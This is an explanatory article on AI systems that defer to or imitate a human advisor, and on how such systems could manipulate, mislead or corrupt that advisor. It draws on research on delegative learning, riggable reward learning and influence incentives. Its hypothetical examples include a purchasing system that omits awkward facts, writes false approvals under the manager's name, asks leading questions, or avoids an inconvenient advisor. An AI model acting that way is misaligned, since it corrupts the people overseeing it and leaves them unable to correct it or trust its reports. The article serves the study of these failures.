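# Manipulation and corruption of the human advisor in AI systems that defer to or imitate people

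## AI designs that defer to or imitate a person

Some AI designs rely on a person to keep the system safe. A deferring system acts by itself in familiar situations and hands the choice to a human advisor in unfamiliar ones. An imitating system, or imitation learner, learns to act as a particular person would in the same situation. That person is called the demonstrator, an advisor who teaches by acting. Researchers proposed both designs because people know a lot about what they want and what is dangerous but have trouble writing it down. The designs work only as long as the person's guidance stays good. Because the person deals with the system every day, researchers who study manipulation and corruption of the advisor investigate whether the system can spoil the guidance it depends on.

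Deferring to a person and imitating one are both familiar designs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations, and a backup driver in an autonomous car. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, called imitation a dominant way of training machine learning systems, since object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators.

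### A hospital case and some basic terms

Suppose a hospital gives its purchasing to an AI system. Every morning the system reads the stock levels, prices and operating schedule, and works out what gloves, drugs and implants to order. It places routine orders itself and sends doubtful ones to one manager, Dana, who approves, changes or refuses them.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of events. A very simple example is "When gloves fall below a week's supply, reorder with probability 0.9, otherwise wait a day." A reward is a numerical score for each step, such as one point for each day that no ward runs short.

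The prior is the set of probabilities the system starts with, and the posterior is the set it has after updating on evidence. Say the system starts 70% sure that a new supplier is reliable, and that reliable suppliers deliver late 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50% of the time. After one late delivery, Bayes' rule gives (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5), so the posterior probability that the supplier is reliable is about 32%.

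A trap is a situation that the system cannot leave and in which most long-term value is lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes action a, but receives 0 forever once it takes action b. In the hospital, a trap might be cancelling the contract with the only maker of a transplant drug, who then permanently sells the capacity to another buyer.

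Regret is the value lost compared with the best policy available to someone who knew the environment. If a buyer who knew how every supplier behaves could run the department for $40 million a year, and the system gets the same results for $42 million, the regret is $2 million a year. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system with its human mentor, who may be good or mediocre, so a system can score well on their measure and still share all of the mentor's blind spots.

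### Why designers bring in a person

The most familiar reason for such designs is that goals are hard to write down. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, warn that reward design is difficult and that an optimizer can exploit a reward function in ways its designer never meant. One exercise in the book is a purchasing problem in which a shop's daily reward is 1.2 for each item sold, minus a rent of 1, 0.05 for each item in storage, and the square root of the number ordered. The reward includes no penalty for running out of stock beyond the missed sales.

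That formula would be terrible for a hospital. A patient can die because an antivenom is missing, and there is no agreed way to weigh one vial of it against fifty boxes of gloves. Dana has no formula either, but she makes the trade-off every week and mostly gets it right. Robotics has a similar problem, even with simple tasks. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The cup may still be dirty even if every motion succeeds, so "clean" needs a separate test that the robot can observe.

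The other reason is that a system that learns by trial and error can make mistakes that nobody can undo. Swapping the actions in Kosoy's two-action example, so that b is the good one, gives a second world that the agent can't tell apart from the first before its first move. Every possible algorithm therefore does badly in at least one of the two worlds. Plaut and colleagues use the name "Heaven or Hell" for this kind of problem, in which an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

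Most of learning theory avoids this by assuming that every error is recoverable, or that the world starts afresh after each episode. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game but not for surgery, and a simulator helps only if it captures everything that matters about the real operating room. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees on the episodic measure, if they cover a broad enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Similarly, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) notes that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in the long run must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including the ruinous ones.

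The solution is to start with some knowledge of what is dangerous. For any task that people can already do, somebody has that knowledge. But much of it is intuition, and Kosoy argues that this makes a learning procedure involving a human a more attractive way to pass it on than a formal specification.

### How a deferring system works

The purchasing system checks the stock and finds that a new brand of surgical suture would save money. It computes the probability that the switch is safe. If the probability is high enough, it places the order. If not, it delegates, letting Dana choose and observing her choice. Her order goes out as if the system had placed it. The system records what she did and what happened afterwards, then updates its posterior, so it may not need to delegate the next time a similar brand turns up.

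Designs differ mostly in how the agent measures its uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues' agent measures the distance between situations and asks for help when the current one is far from any it has seen. Kosoy's agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and delegates to the advisor unless it is confident that its intended action is safe.

Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose model of the world also allows for a huge loss that has never occurred. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and, according to its model, a great deal to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to a fixed threshold, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor, who can be a human operator. It also hands over control at random moments, less and less often, so that it can learn good strategies from the mentor.

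In all of these designs, the system is supposed to need its advisor less over time. Plaut and colleagues formally require both the rate of questions and the average regret per step to fall toward zero. For Dana, this means that after a few years she sees only odd orders and has less everyday experience of purchasing to judge them by.

Besides keeping the agent out of traps, the advisor can help it learn its goal. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay Kosoy published in 2017, the agent does not know the reward function, while the advisor knows both the reward and the environment. Each delegated choice therefore settles the case at hand and also provides evidence about the reward. The guarantees in this line of work depend on assumptions about the advisor, for example that the advisor never steps into a trap and has some chance of picking the best action.

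### How an imitating system works

An imitation learner learns from records of a person's actions. For the hospital, these might be five years of Dana's orders, each stored with the stock levels and prices she saw. The designer fits a model that predicts her action from the situation. The model might predict that in a case like today's, Dana buys from the cheaper supplier 80% of the time. The system then buys from the cheaper supplier with probability 0.8. Fitting a policy directly to the records is called behavior cloning.

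An imitator's own actions can lead it into situations its demonstrator never faced. Suppose the system orders slightly too much saline every week. After two months the storeroom is full. That never happened under Dana, so the records don't show what she would do. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. One remedy is to keep the person available during use. Gao and colleagues cover robots that request help and set-ups in which a human takes over when the robot goes wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built an imitator that asks the demonstrator when its leading models of her predict different actions. An imitator that does this is also deferring to a person, so the two families overlap.

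Gammelli and colleagues also tell designers to ask who the expert is. It may be a human operator, an existing control program, historical data or a mixture of several experts. What a system treats as Dana's orders could easily be a mixture of orders from Dana, her deputy and whatever software the hospital used before.

### Christiano's account of mimicry

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an early case for imitation as a safety method in a series of blog essays on AI control. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he describes an AI system that copies a human expert, who defines a goal implicitly by showing how to achieve it. He finds the method attractive because it can convey very complex goals with few assumptions, and because a system that fails to learn the intended behavior is still unlikely to pursue a hostile goal.

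Designers also choose how closely a learner copies the expert. A "liberal" learner tries to infer what the expert really wants and then pursues that, possibly by very different means. For example, it might infer from Dana's records that she likes low costs, and close three storerooms. A "conservative" learner must do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large class, which in practice means doing roughly what the expert does. Christiano reasons mainly about the conservative version because he does not trust a program's guess about human values to judge plans very different from anything the human has done.

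Christiano's mechanism in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is a game with three players. Hugh is a human expert, Arthur is a program that has to learn Hugh's task, and Eva is a program that guesses which of them did a piece of work. Eva is trained to guess correctly, and Arthur is trained to produce work that Eva attributes to Hugh. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano matches this game to a 2004 algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Eva has to train against all the strategies Arthur has used so far, because if it trained only against the latest one, the two programs could keep cycling through the same strategies.

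The scheme fails when Arthur cannot do something that Hugh does. In Christiano's example, Hugh sometimes collects a star while playing a video game, and Arthur can't learn how. Eva may then learn to label any player who collects a star as human. Arthur tries to collect stars, fails, and ends up with very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score by other means. *Against mimicry* explains that the usual fallback is to maximize something instead, such as a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behavior. Christiano calls this sensible but wanted to avoid some of the problems that come with maximization.

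His own solution is for the human to meet the program halfway. Hugh still does the task, but he also tries to look like Arthur to Eva, so he stops collecting stars. Arthur can then learn anything the two of them can do so similarly that Eva cannot tell them apart. This may be very little. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns no way of moving.

Christiano argued that this game is safer because no part of it optimizes for consequences in the outside world. Arthur and Eva are only playing a guessing game, and Hugh alone chooses actions for their results. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. He also thought it important to get imitation working, because practical systems may be able to manipulate their users well before they can imitate them. Training such a system on its user's approval would be risky, and pure imitation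 would not yet be possible.

The argument is good as far as Arthur's objective goes, but it relies heavily on Hugh. In the 2004 scheme, the learner never outperforms the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that a linear measurement can pick up. Christiano proposes to overcome the performance limit by bootstrapping, in which the system imitates a human who has AI assistants produced by the same kind of training. This could take the system well past human level, but it also makes Hugh's demonstrations depend on earlier versions of the program that copies him. Under meeting halfway, Hugh also changes his behavior to suit the program, so he is no longer a fixed standard.

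The finished system would mostly run without Hugh. It would consult him on a few decisions, picked at random or because another program flags a possible error. The whole system would then pause while Hugh works out what he would do. He wouldn't see what Arthur proposed, so the proposal couldn't influence his answer in that round.

### Three channels and how they fail

The human advisor steers these systems through choices, feedback and demonstrations. Choices are the decisions the system delegates to her. Feedback is what she tells the system about its work, such as ratings, approvals and corrections. Demonstrations are records of her doing the job herself.

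Corruption is any change, whatever its cause, that stops the advisor's choices, feedback or demonstrations from providing the intended guidance. The 2017 essay on delegative inverse reinforcement learning gives several examples: sabotage of the communication line between the operator and the AI, manipulation of the operator, and replacement of the operator by a different entity. A sequel, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows for "corrupt" states that compromise the reward signal as well as the advisor.

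Manipulation is corruption that happens because it serves the system's objective or because training favored it. It does not require malice. Suppose the hospital scores the purchasing system on how often Dana approves its proposals. Versions that leave out awkward facts about a supplier get more approvals, so training keeps them, and Dana ends up with a false picture of the market. The 2020 paper *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the general problem. If an agent maximizes its reward while still learning from a human what the reward is, the human's feedback becomes a target for optimization, and the agent can influence the learning process by manipulating the human.

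Drift is a gradual change in the advisor that comes from using the system, even though no objective favors it. Dana might check every referred order for the first six months, find nearly all of them fine, and by the second year approve them in a few seconds each. The system would have the same score if she still read every page.

Hijacking takes over the channel that carries Dana's decisions to the system, without changing her judgment. For example, a fraudster with her password approves orders from his own company, and the system treats the approvals as hers. A system could also hijack the channel itself by writing false approvals into the log under her name. If it does so because approvals raise its score, the hijacking is manipulation in the sense above, even though nobody has changed Dana's mind.

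These problems need different fixes. A better password stops the fraudster but doesn't help if the advisor has stopped reading. Taking approvals out of the score removes one motive for misleading Dana, but she may still get careless.

Each channel is vulnerable in a different way. Dana's choices depend on presentation, and the system picks which alternatives she sees, in what order and how close to the deadline. She will usually approve a referral that arrives at ten to six with one option filled in. Her feedback depends on what she can observe, so if she bases her monthly rating on the system's own summary, a ward shortage that the summary omits never lowers the score.

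Demonstrations are probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose the hospital retrains the system every quarter on Dana's latest orders, and Dana now usually starts from the system's draft and changes a line or two. The orders are recorded under her name, but much of their content comes from the earlier system, and the next version learns it as hers.

None of this establishes how often such things happen. It is still unclear whether a system that relies on Dana will change her, through planning, selection in training or daily use, and whether its designers can prevent that without losing the guidance they wanted from her.

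## When a learning system gains by changing its advisor

A system has an influence incentive when it can score better on its objective by changing its advisor. Designers create this incentive, usually by accident, when they score a system on a goal it is still learning from a person. Such a system can raise its score by getting better at the task or by steering the person toward an easier goal.

### A leading question

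Suppose the hospital lets Dana choose between two goals for its purchasing system. G1 is to keep every ward fully stocked, which is hard, so the best value the system can reach by that standard is 6. G2 is to stay within budget, which is easier, so the best value it can reach by that standard is 10. If the system asks a neutral question, Dana will choose G1 with probability 0.7 and G2 with probability 0.3, so the expected value of asking it is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2.

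The system could instead spend a week assembling charts of wasteful spending, then ask Dana whether she agrees that the budget comes first. This lowers the payoff by 1 and makes G2 95% likely. The expected value is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.8, so a system that maximizes it asks the leading question. It would do so for any reduction below 2.6. Every chart may be accurate, and Dana may sincerely believe her answer. The problem is that the calculation treats G2 as the right goal simply because she ended up endorsing it.

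Now suppose that the right goal is fixed before the conversation starts. It is G1 with probability 0.7, a neutral question reveals it, and pursuing the wrong goal is worth 0. The neutral question is still worth 7.2, but the system no longer gains by asking Dana the leading question instead. Dana answers "G2" to the leading question 95% of the time whichever goal is right, so the answer carries no information. A system that follows it gets 0.05 × 0.7 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 10 − 1, or about 2.1. Ignoring the answer and pursuing G1 would get 3.2, and pursuing G1 without asking any question would get 4.2.

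### Looking for a path through the advisor

Causal influence diagrams help designers find such incentives before they build a system. A diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, its objective and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In the leading-question example, one arrow runs from the system's action (how it asks) to the advisor's state (what Dana believes and cares about), another from her state to her advice, and a third from her advice to the objective.

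In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its expected score would differ when its action changed that variable and all the action's other effects stayed the same. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the objective. In their example, a recommender system picks posts to maximize clicks. Posts change the user's opinions and opinions change clicks, so such a path exists. The system might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

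A system has an incentive to control a variable only if controlling it is useful and the system is able to influence it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate this with a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Student illness matters too, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision can't affect it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies much the same test to intention, showing that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its utility.

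The advisor's state includes what she can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an assistant's action that leaves the human with a less informative observation than another available action would. A purchasing system that buries a shortage report on page forty influences Dana's advice without changing her values.

When the right goal is a fact, Dana's advice affects the objective only through the system's later actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) argues that such a system gains from influencing the advice only by making it more informative. The argument assumes, among other things, that the advice has no direct effect on the world or on the reward. The incentive can still be harmful, because the system might forcefully interrogate the user to learn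 her preferences faster.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow marks a possible effect that may turn out to be zero. It also can't rank incentives by strength. Its accuracy depends on what the designer knows. If nobody realizes that the system's weekly summaries shape Dana's views, the diagram will lack an arrow for that effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and points out that even a real incentive changes nothing unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

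### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, gives a general theory of leading questions. In its model, a learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each possible reward function after a complete history of actions and observations. The expected reward function for that history is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by those probabilities.

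A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function, as predicted in advance, and unriggable if it can't. The learning process in Dana's system is riggable because the expected reward function is 0.7 of G1 plus 0.3 of G2 with a neutral question, but 0.05 of G1 plus 0.95 of G2 with a leading one.

An uninfluenceable process meets the stricter condition that the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is. The agent learns about the reward only by learning which environment it is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but they can't change P(R | μ).

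Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if that is the goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if that is the goal. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin flip, the process is unriggable because both parents offer the same odds, but it is still influenceable because the choice of parent decides the answer whenever the two would disagree.

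Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, but each has an uninfluenceable counterpart, perhaps over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function and therefore the same optimal behavior. This counterpart can have strange goals. In the example of the coin-flip parents, one of those goals is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

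An unriggable process can therefore still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The swap leaves each reward function with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing a game is much easier than winning one.

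### What a system gives up in order to rig

A rigging agent may choose an action that is worse by every goal it could end up with. In the example of the parents who are certain to disagree, suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker for 10 − 1 = 9 beats becoming a doctor for 1. Yet in this model, asking the father would allow at best 10 by the banker standard and 1 by the doctor standard, compared with 9 and 0 after asking the mother.

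Armstrong and colleagues proved that an optimal agent never accepts this kind of guaranteed loss if its learning process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, the reward functions can always be relabeled so that the optimal agent does accept one. A riggable process may therefore look harmless only because of the particular rewards it happens to have.

They also trained agents by trial and error in a small grid containing a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the experimenters treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. In one version, she was certain to say "banker". The agent's reward function would change only if she actually answered, so it went to her before going to the money and finished with 9.5. A comparison agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, went straight to the money and finished with 9.9.

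The agent did much worse when both parents were certain to say "doctor". Until it asked someone, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it avoided both parents and took the money. This scored 4.9 by the mixed reward but −0.1 by the correct one, while the comparison agent scored 0.9. An agent may therefore avoid asking an advisor who would give an inconvenient answer.

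Making the learning process uninfluenceable would solve this, but it is hard to reconcile with the reasons for having an advisor. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would have to settle many questions rigorously beforehand, including what counts as "asking" or a "parent". But the hospital relies on Dana because nobody can write down everything she knows.

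The system would also need a correct account of how Dana's behavior reflects the right goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers an agent that overrides a person's choices. The person's new behavior fits equally well with the theory that she now wants what the agent made her pursue and the theory that she wants what she always wanted but the agent has overridden her. A designer who gets this wrong could build a system that treats manipulated answers as good evidence.

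### When the evidence itself is corrupt

An agent with no interest in spoiling its evidence can still fail because the evidence is bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this with corrupt-reward decision processes. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one, which it can distort in some states but not others. The agent sees only the observed reward, but its regret depends on the true one. In one example, a household robot learns that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, which makes the sensor give the highest possible reading.

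Without any assumptions about the corruption, no learner can do well in every case. The robot, for example, cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false. The proof pairs each world with a second one, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

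Even under fairly generous assumptions, a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize the true reward can do badly. Suppose it knows that only a few states are corrupt, that it can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Its average regret can still be 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, this is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best on the evidence, which may be corrupt. It never discovers the mistake, because it can observe a state's reward only while it is there.

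Evidence from other states can solve this problem. The robot can ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is valuable, and the short circuit won't affect the answer. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three of them will be correct.

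The kind of evidence a system learns from also matters. Careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory can cover any state, and so can stories about it. But a person's actions mostly reveal the value of states she can reach from her current one, so a system that learns by watching her has fewer independent checks and can still be misled.

For a human advisor, all this works if the corruption depends on where she is when she gives the advice. Dana might misjudge a supplier while she is on the phone with its salesman and judge it well in her office the next day. But if the system has persuaded her of something false, she will believe it wherever she is, so asking her in several places will produce the same wrong answer.

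### How strong the incentive is in each design

The path test doesn't measure strength, so a comparison of designs has to consider how much each system could gain by changing its advisor.

The incentive is strongest when a system plans ahead to maximize a reward it is still learning, because the advisor's answer determines how everything afterward is scored. If G1 and G2 were worth 6 and 10 every month, the leading question would add 2.6 every month and subtract 1 only once.

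*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Under his original preferences, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100. Once converted, he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper argues that the usual method of training chatbots on human preferences resembles an even more permissive objective, in which the person judges the whole interaction by their final views. Flattery or hidden information may have produced those views.

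Delegation gives the system a weaker incentive to change its advisor, at least when the reward doesn't depend on the advisor's opinion. In Kosoy's set-up, the agent's earlier actions can still affect the reward by changing the advisor's state and so her choice. But persuading Dana would change only the orders she decides, not what counts as a good order. If she decides 2% of all orders, the system can gain only on those, and only where she would otherwise have made a lower-reward choice. The gain would be much larger if her choices also taught the system its goal through a riggable process.

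A delegating system might gain more by avoiding its advisor than by persuading her. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyzed agents whose chosen actions are sometimes replaced by a supervisor. Some common learning algorithms completely ignore the replacements, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid replacements that lower their reward. Two purchasing systems with the same delegation rules but different learning algorithms could therefore treat Dana quite differently.

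A pure imitator has no influence incentive in its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the recorded actions. It might be, for example, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the order Dana actually placed. The records already exist when training starts, so the model can't lower its loss by influencing Dana. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which asks its demonstrator when it is unsure, is likewise designed to make events unfold much as they would have if she had acted throughout.

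This holds only while the system is trained solely to imitate. If the hospital also rewards it for quick approvals, it can again gain by influencing Dana. Repeated retraining on new records is a harder problem, because it can select for influence on the advisor even when each loss covers only the present step.

### Influence without an incentive

A system with no incentive to change its advisor may change her anyway. Everitt and colleagues designed their path test to exclude side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes Dana in the same way, there is no instrumental control incentive if the change has no effect on the score. Software that handles all the routine orders will leave her out of practice whether or not this improves its score, and an imitator can change the person it imitates just by acting around her.

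Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that covers some of these side effects. They say a system has an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Under this definition, scoring the system by a goal fixed at the start doesn't guarantee safety. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and then keeps encouraging him while he is unhappy.

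A system with a fixed goal can also stop a person from changing when he should. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging these ways of thinking even if Charlie would have questioned them on his own. A designer who checked only for an incentive to change Charlie's mind could easily miss this.

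## Delegation to an advisor who can be corrupted

Once a system has misled its advisor, asking her again produces the same wrong answer. Vanessa Kosoy's work on delegative learning therefore aims to prevent the system from misleading her in the first place. While the advisor is still reliable, the system can use the actions she avoids as evidence about which actions would corrupt her.

In each round, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. It delegates when every action open to it has too high an expected loss compared with what someone who knew the true environment would do.

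### Learning from what the advisor avoids

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital free software that writes the briefings Dana reads before deciding on orders. Either Dana or the purchasing system can switch the software on for a day. Call this action X. The purchasing system starts with a 5% probability that the briefings are so slanted that one day's use would permanently corrupt Dana, and a 95% probability that they are harmless.

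Suppose also that Dana knows whether X would corrupt her or is harmless. If it would corrupt her, she never takes it. If it is harmless, she takes it on half of the days the system leaves to her.

The system delegates ten times and Dana never takes X. This outcome is certain if X is corrupting, but has a probability of only (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, if X is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X is corrupting is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,024), or about 98%. It was 30% after three delegations and 63% after five. If X were harmless, Dana would probably have used it within the first few days, and the system could then have ruled out the danger. Either way, the system learns whether X is corrupting without anyone being corrupted.

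If Dana has no idea that the briefings might be slanted, she takes X half the time whether or not it is corrupting. Ten days without it are then equally likely in both cases, so the probability stays at 5%. If the package is corrupting, there is a 99.9% chance that Dana switches it on at least once in ten delegations and is corrupted without any help from the system. A system that wrongly assumed she knew about the danger would make things worse, because the first time she used the package, it would conclude that X was harmless and start using X itself.

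A more careful system would allow for both possibilities, for example by giving Dana a 50% chance of recognizing a corrupting package. Ten days without X would still raise the probability of danger to 96%, because by far the best explanation is that she knows about the danger. But if she takes X on the first day, the probability falls only to 2.6%, rather than to zero. Her use of X is much weaker evidence of safety than her avoidance of it is of danger, and X may have just corrupted her.

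### How rational the advisor has to be

In the setting of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can learn the reward only from the advisor's choices, so she has to favor good actions. Kosoy models her as a soft maximizer, whose chance of taking an action falls exponentially with how bad the action is. If V is the best long-run value available in a situation, and Q is the best value still available after action a, then

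P(a) ≤ e^(−β(V − Q)) × P(her most likely action).

β measures how rational she is. Values range from 0 to 1 and cover the whole future, with most of the weight on roughly the next t rounds, so t is the planning horizon. If β is 500, an action that loses 1% of all future value is at most e^(−5), or 0.7%, as likely as her favorite action.

A wasted round loses only about 1/t of the total value, so this rule allows small mistakes but almost rules out traps. In Kosoy's example, one action leads into a trap, one earns nothing for the round, and one earns 1. With t = 1,000,000 and β = 10,000, the advisor could take the good action only 1% more often than the useless one, but her chance of entering the trap in any round would be at most about e^(−10,000). She would earn about half the available reward on her own. An agent that watches her for long enough can work out which action she takes most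 often, take it every time, and earn nearly all of the reward.

Kosoy proved that the agent's loss relative to the best policy goes to zero as t grows, if β grows faster than t^(2/3). A commenter on the essay explained the exponent as a balance between the loss from acting alone and the loss from delegating. In this explanation, the agent delegates whenever its best action has an expected loss above t^(−1/x)/β, where x is to be chosen.

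When the agent acts alone, each round costs it at most this threshold. About t rounds matter, so the total is about t^(1−1/x)/β.

Each delegation has an expected loss of at most about 1/β, because under the exponential rule the advisor takes an action with loss L with probability at most e^(−βL), and L × e^(−βL) is never more than 1/(eβ). The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree enough about the advisor's behavior for her choice to be informative. If they all predicted the same behavior, her most likely action would be optimal under all of them, and the agent could take it without delegating. Each delegation yields information at least on the order of t^(−2/x), and the agent has a limited amount to learn, so it delegates at most about t^(2/x) times. The total expected loss from delegation is therefore at most about t^(2/x)/β.

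Raising the threshold reduces the number of delegations but makes mistakes worse when the agent acts alone. The two totals grow at the same rate when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Both are then about t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3). Ignoring constants, an agent with a horizon of a million rounds would delegate in about 10,000 of them.

The condition is easy to meet when each action affects only the next reward. Kosoy notes that someone who softly maximizes that reward has a β proportional to t, which is more than enough. The condition is harder to meet when there are traps. One reader objected that a soft maximizer takes every action with some probability, so the agent must sometimes fall into a trap and lose everything from then on. Kosoy replied that the theorem describes a family of agents and advisors, one pair for each horizon, rather than one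 agent running forever, and that the chance of a fatal mistake goes to zero as the horizon grows.

This answers the mathematical objection, but lengthening the system's planning horizon doesn't make Dana more careful. If she had a fixed 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal slip at each referral, the chance of disaster over 10,000 referrals would be 63%. The agent also has to know β, or have a safe guess at it, to get the best guarantee.

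### Adding corruption to the model

Kosoy first modeled corruption as an irreversible event. The event is avoidable if some policy can earn nearly all of the available value and, with probability approaching 1, avoid the event for much longer than the planning horizon.

Before she is corrupted, the advisor is a soft maximizer of an altered reward. She acts as if the agent would deliberately minimize the true reward from the moment of corruption onward. After she is corrupted, her behavior can be anything.

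In the altered problem, nothing that happens after corruption affects the score, so it doesn't matter that the advisor has become useless. Corruption is like any other trap, and the agent learns to avoid it by watching the advisor avoid it. Because corruption can be avoided, the best score in the altered problem is almost as high as in the real one, so the agent loses very little by acting as if nothing after corruption counted.

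However, this requires an advisor who is extremely afraid of corruption. Dana would have to treat a slanted briefing as though the hospital would buy the worst possible supplies forever. Kosoy herself considered this requirement much too strong. By the time the advisor is corrupted, the agent might know enough to detect it and continue without the advisor. Even an agent with only its prior can usually do better than the worst possible policy.

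A few months later, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* removed the assumption that the agent does its worst. It gives each action an implied loss based on how the advisor behaves. Her favorite action has an implied loss of zero, an action she would never take has an infinite one, and the exponential rule sets the values in between. The main condition is that the implied losses over any course of action add up to at least the real losses, apart from an error that vanishes as the horizon grows.

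This allows the advisor to do anything in corrupt states, as long as every route into them includes an action she would never take. That action's implied loss is infinite, so it is at least as large as any loss that follows. Dana meets this condition only if she knows about the slanted briefings.

The same formalism covers partial corruption. In some states, the advisor may still be fairly sensible but understate the loss from each action by up to δ, as Dana would if she were always a little too lenient toward one supplier. The theorem still holds if her reluctance to enter those states is large enough to outweigh all the later understatement, which comes to about δ × t for corruption near the start. β still has to grow faster than t^(2/3).

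With t = 1,000 and δ = 0.0001, the extra reluctance has to be about 0.1. If β is 1,000, this makes the actions leading to the corrupt state e^(−100) times as likely as they would be without it. The advisor can therefore be slightly corruptible only if she almost never takes the path to that state. This condition fits drift poorly, because in drift each step is small and she takes it without much thought.

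### The merely sane advisor

Kosoy's October 2017 essay on a "merely sane" advisor requires less of the human. The agent can observe the reward, so it needs the advisor mainly to show it which actions are safe. She has to avoid any action that destroys long-term value and take a nearly optimal action with at least some small probability ε. If every available action is safe, an advisor who chooses at random can meet both conditions.

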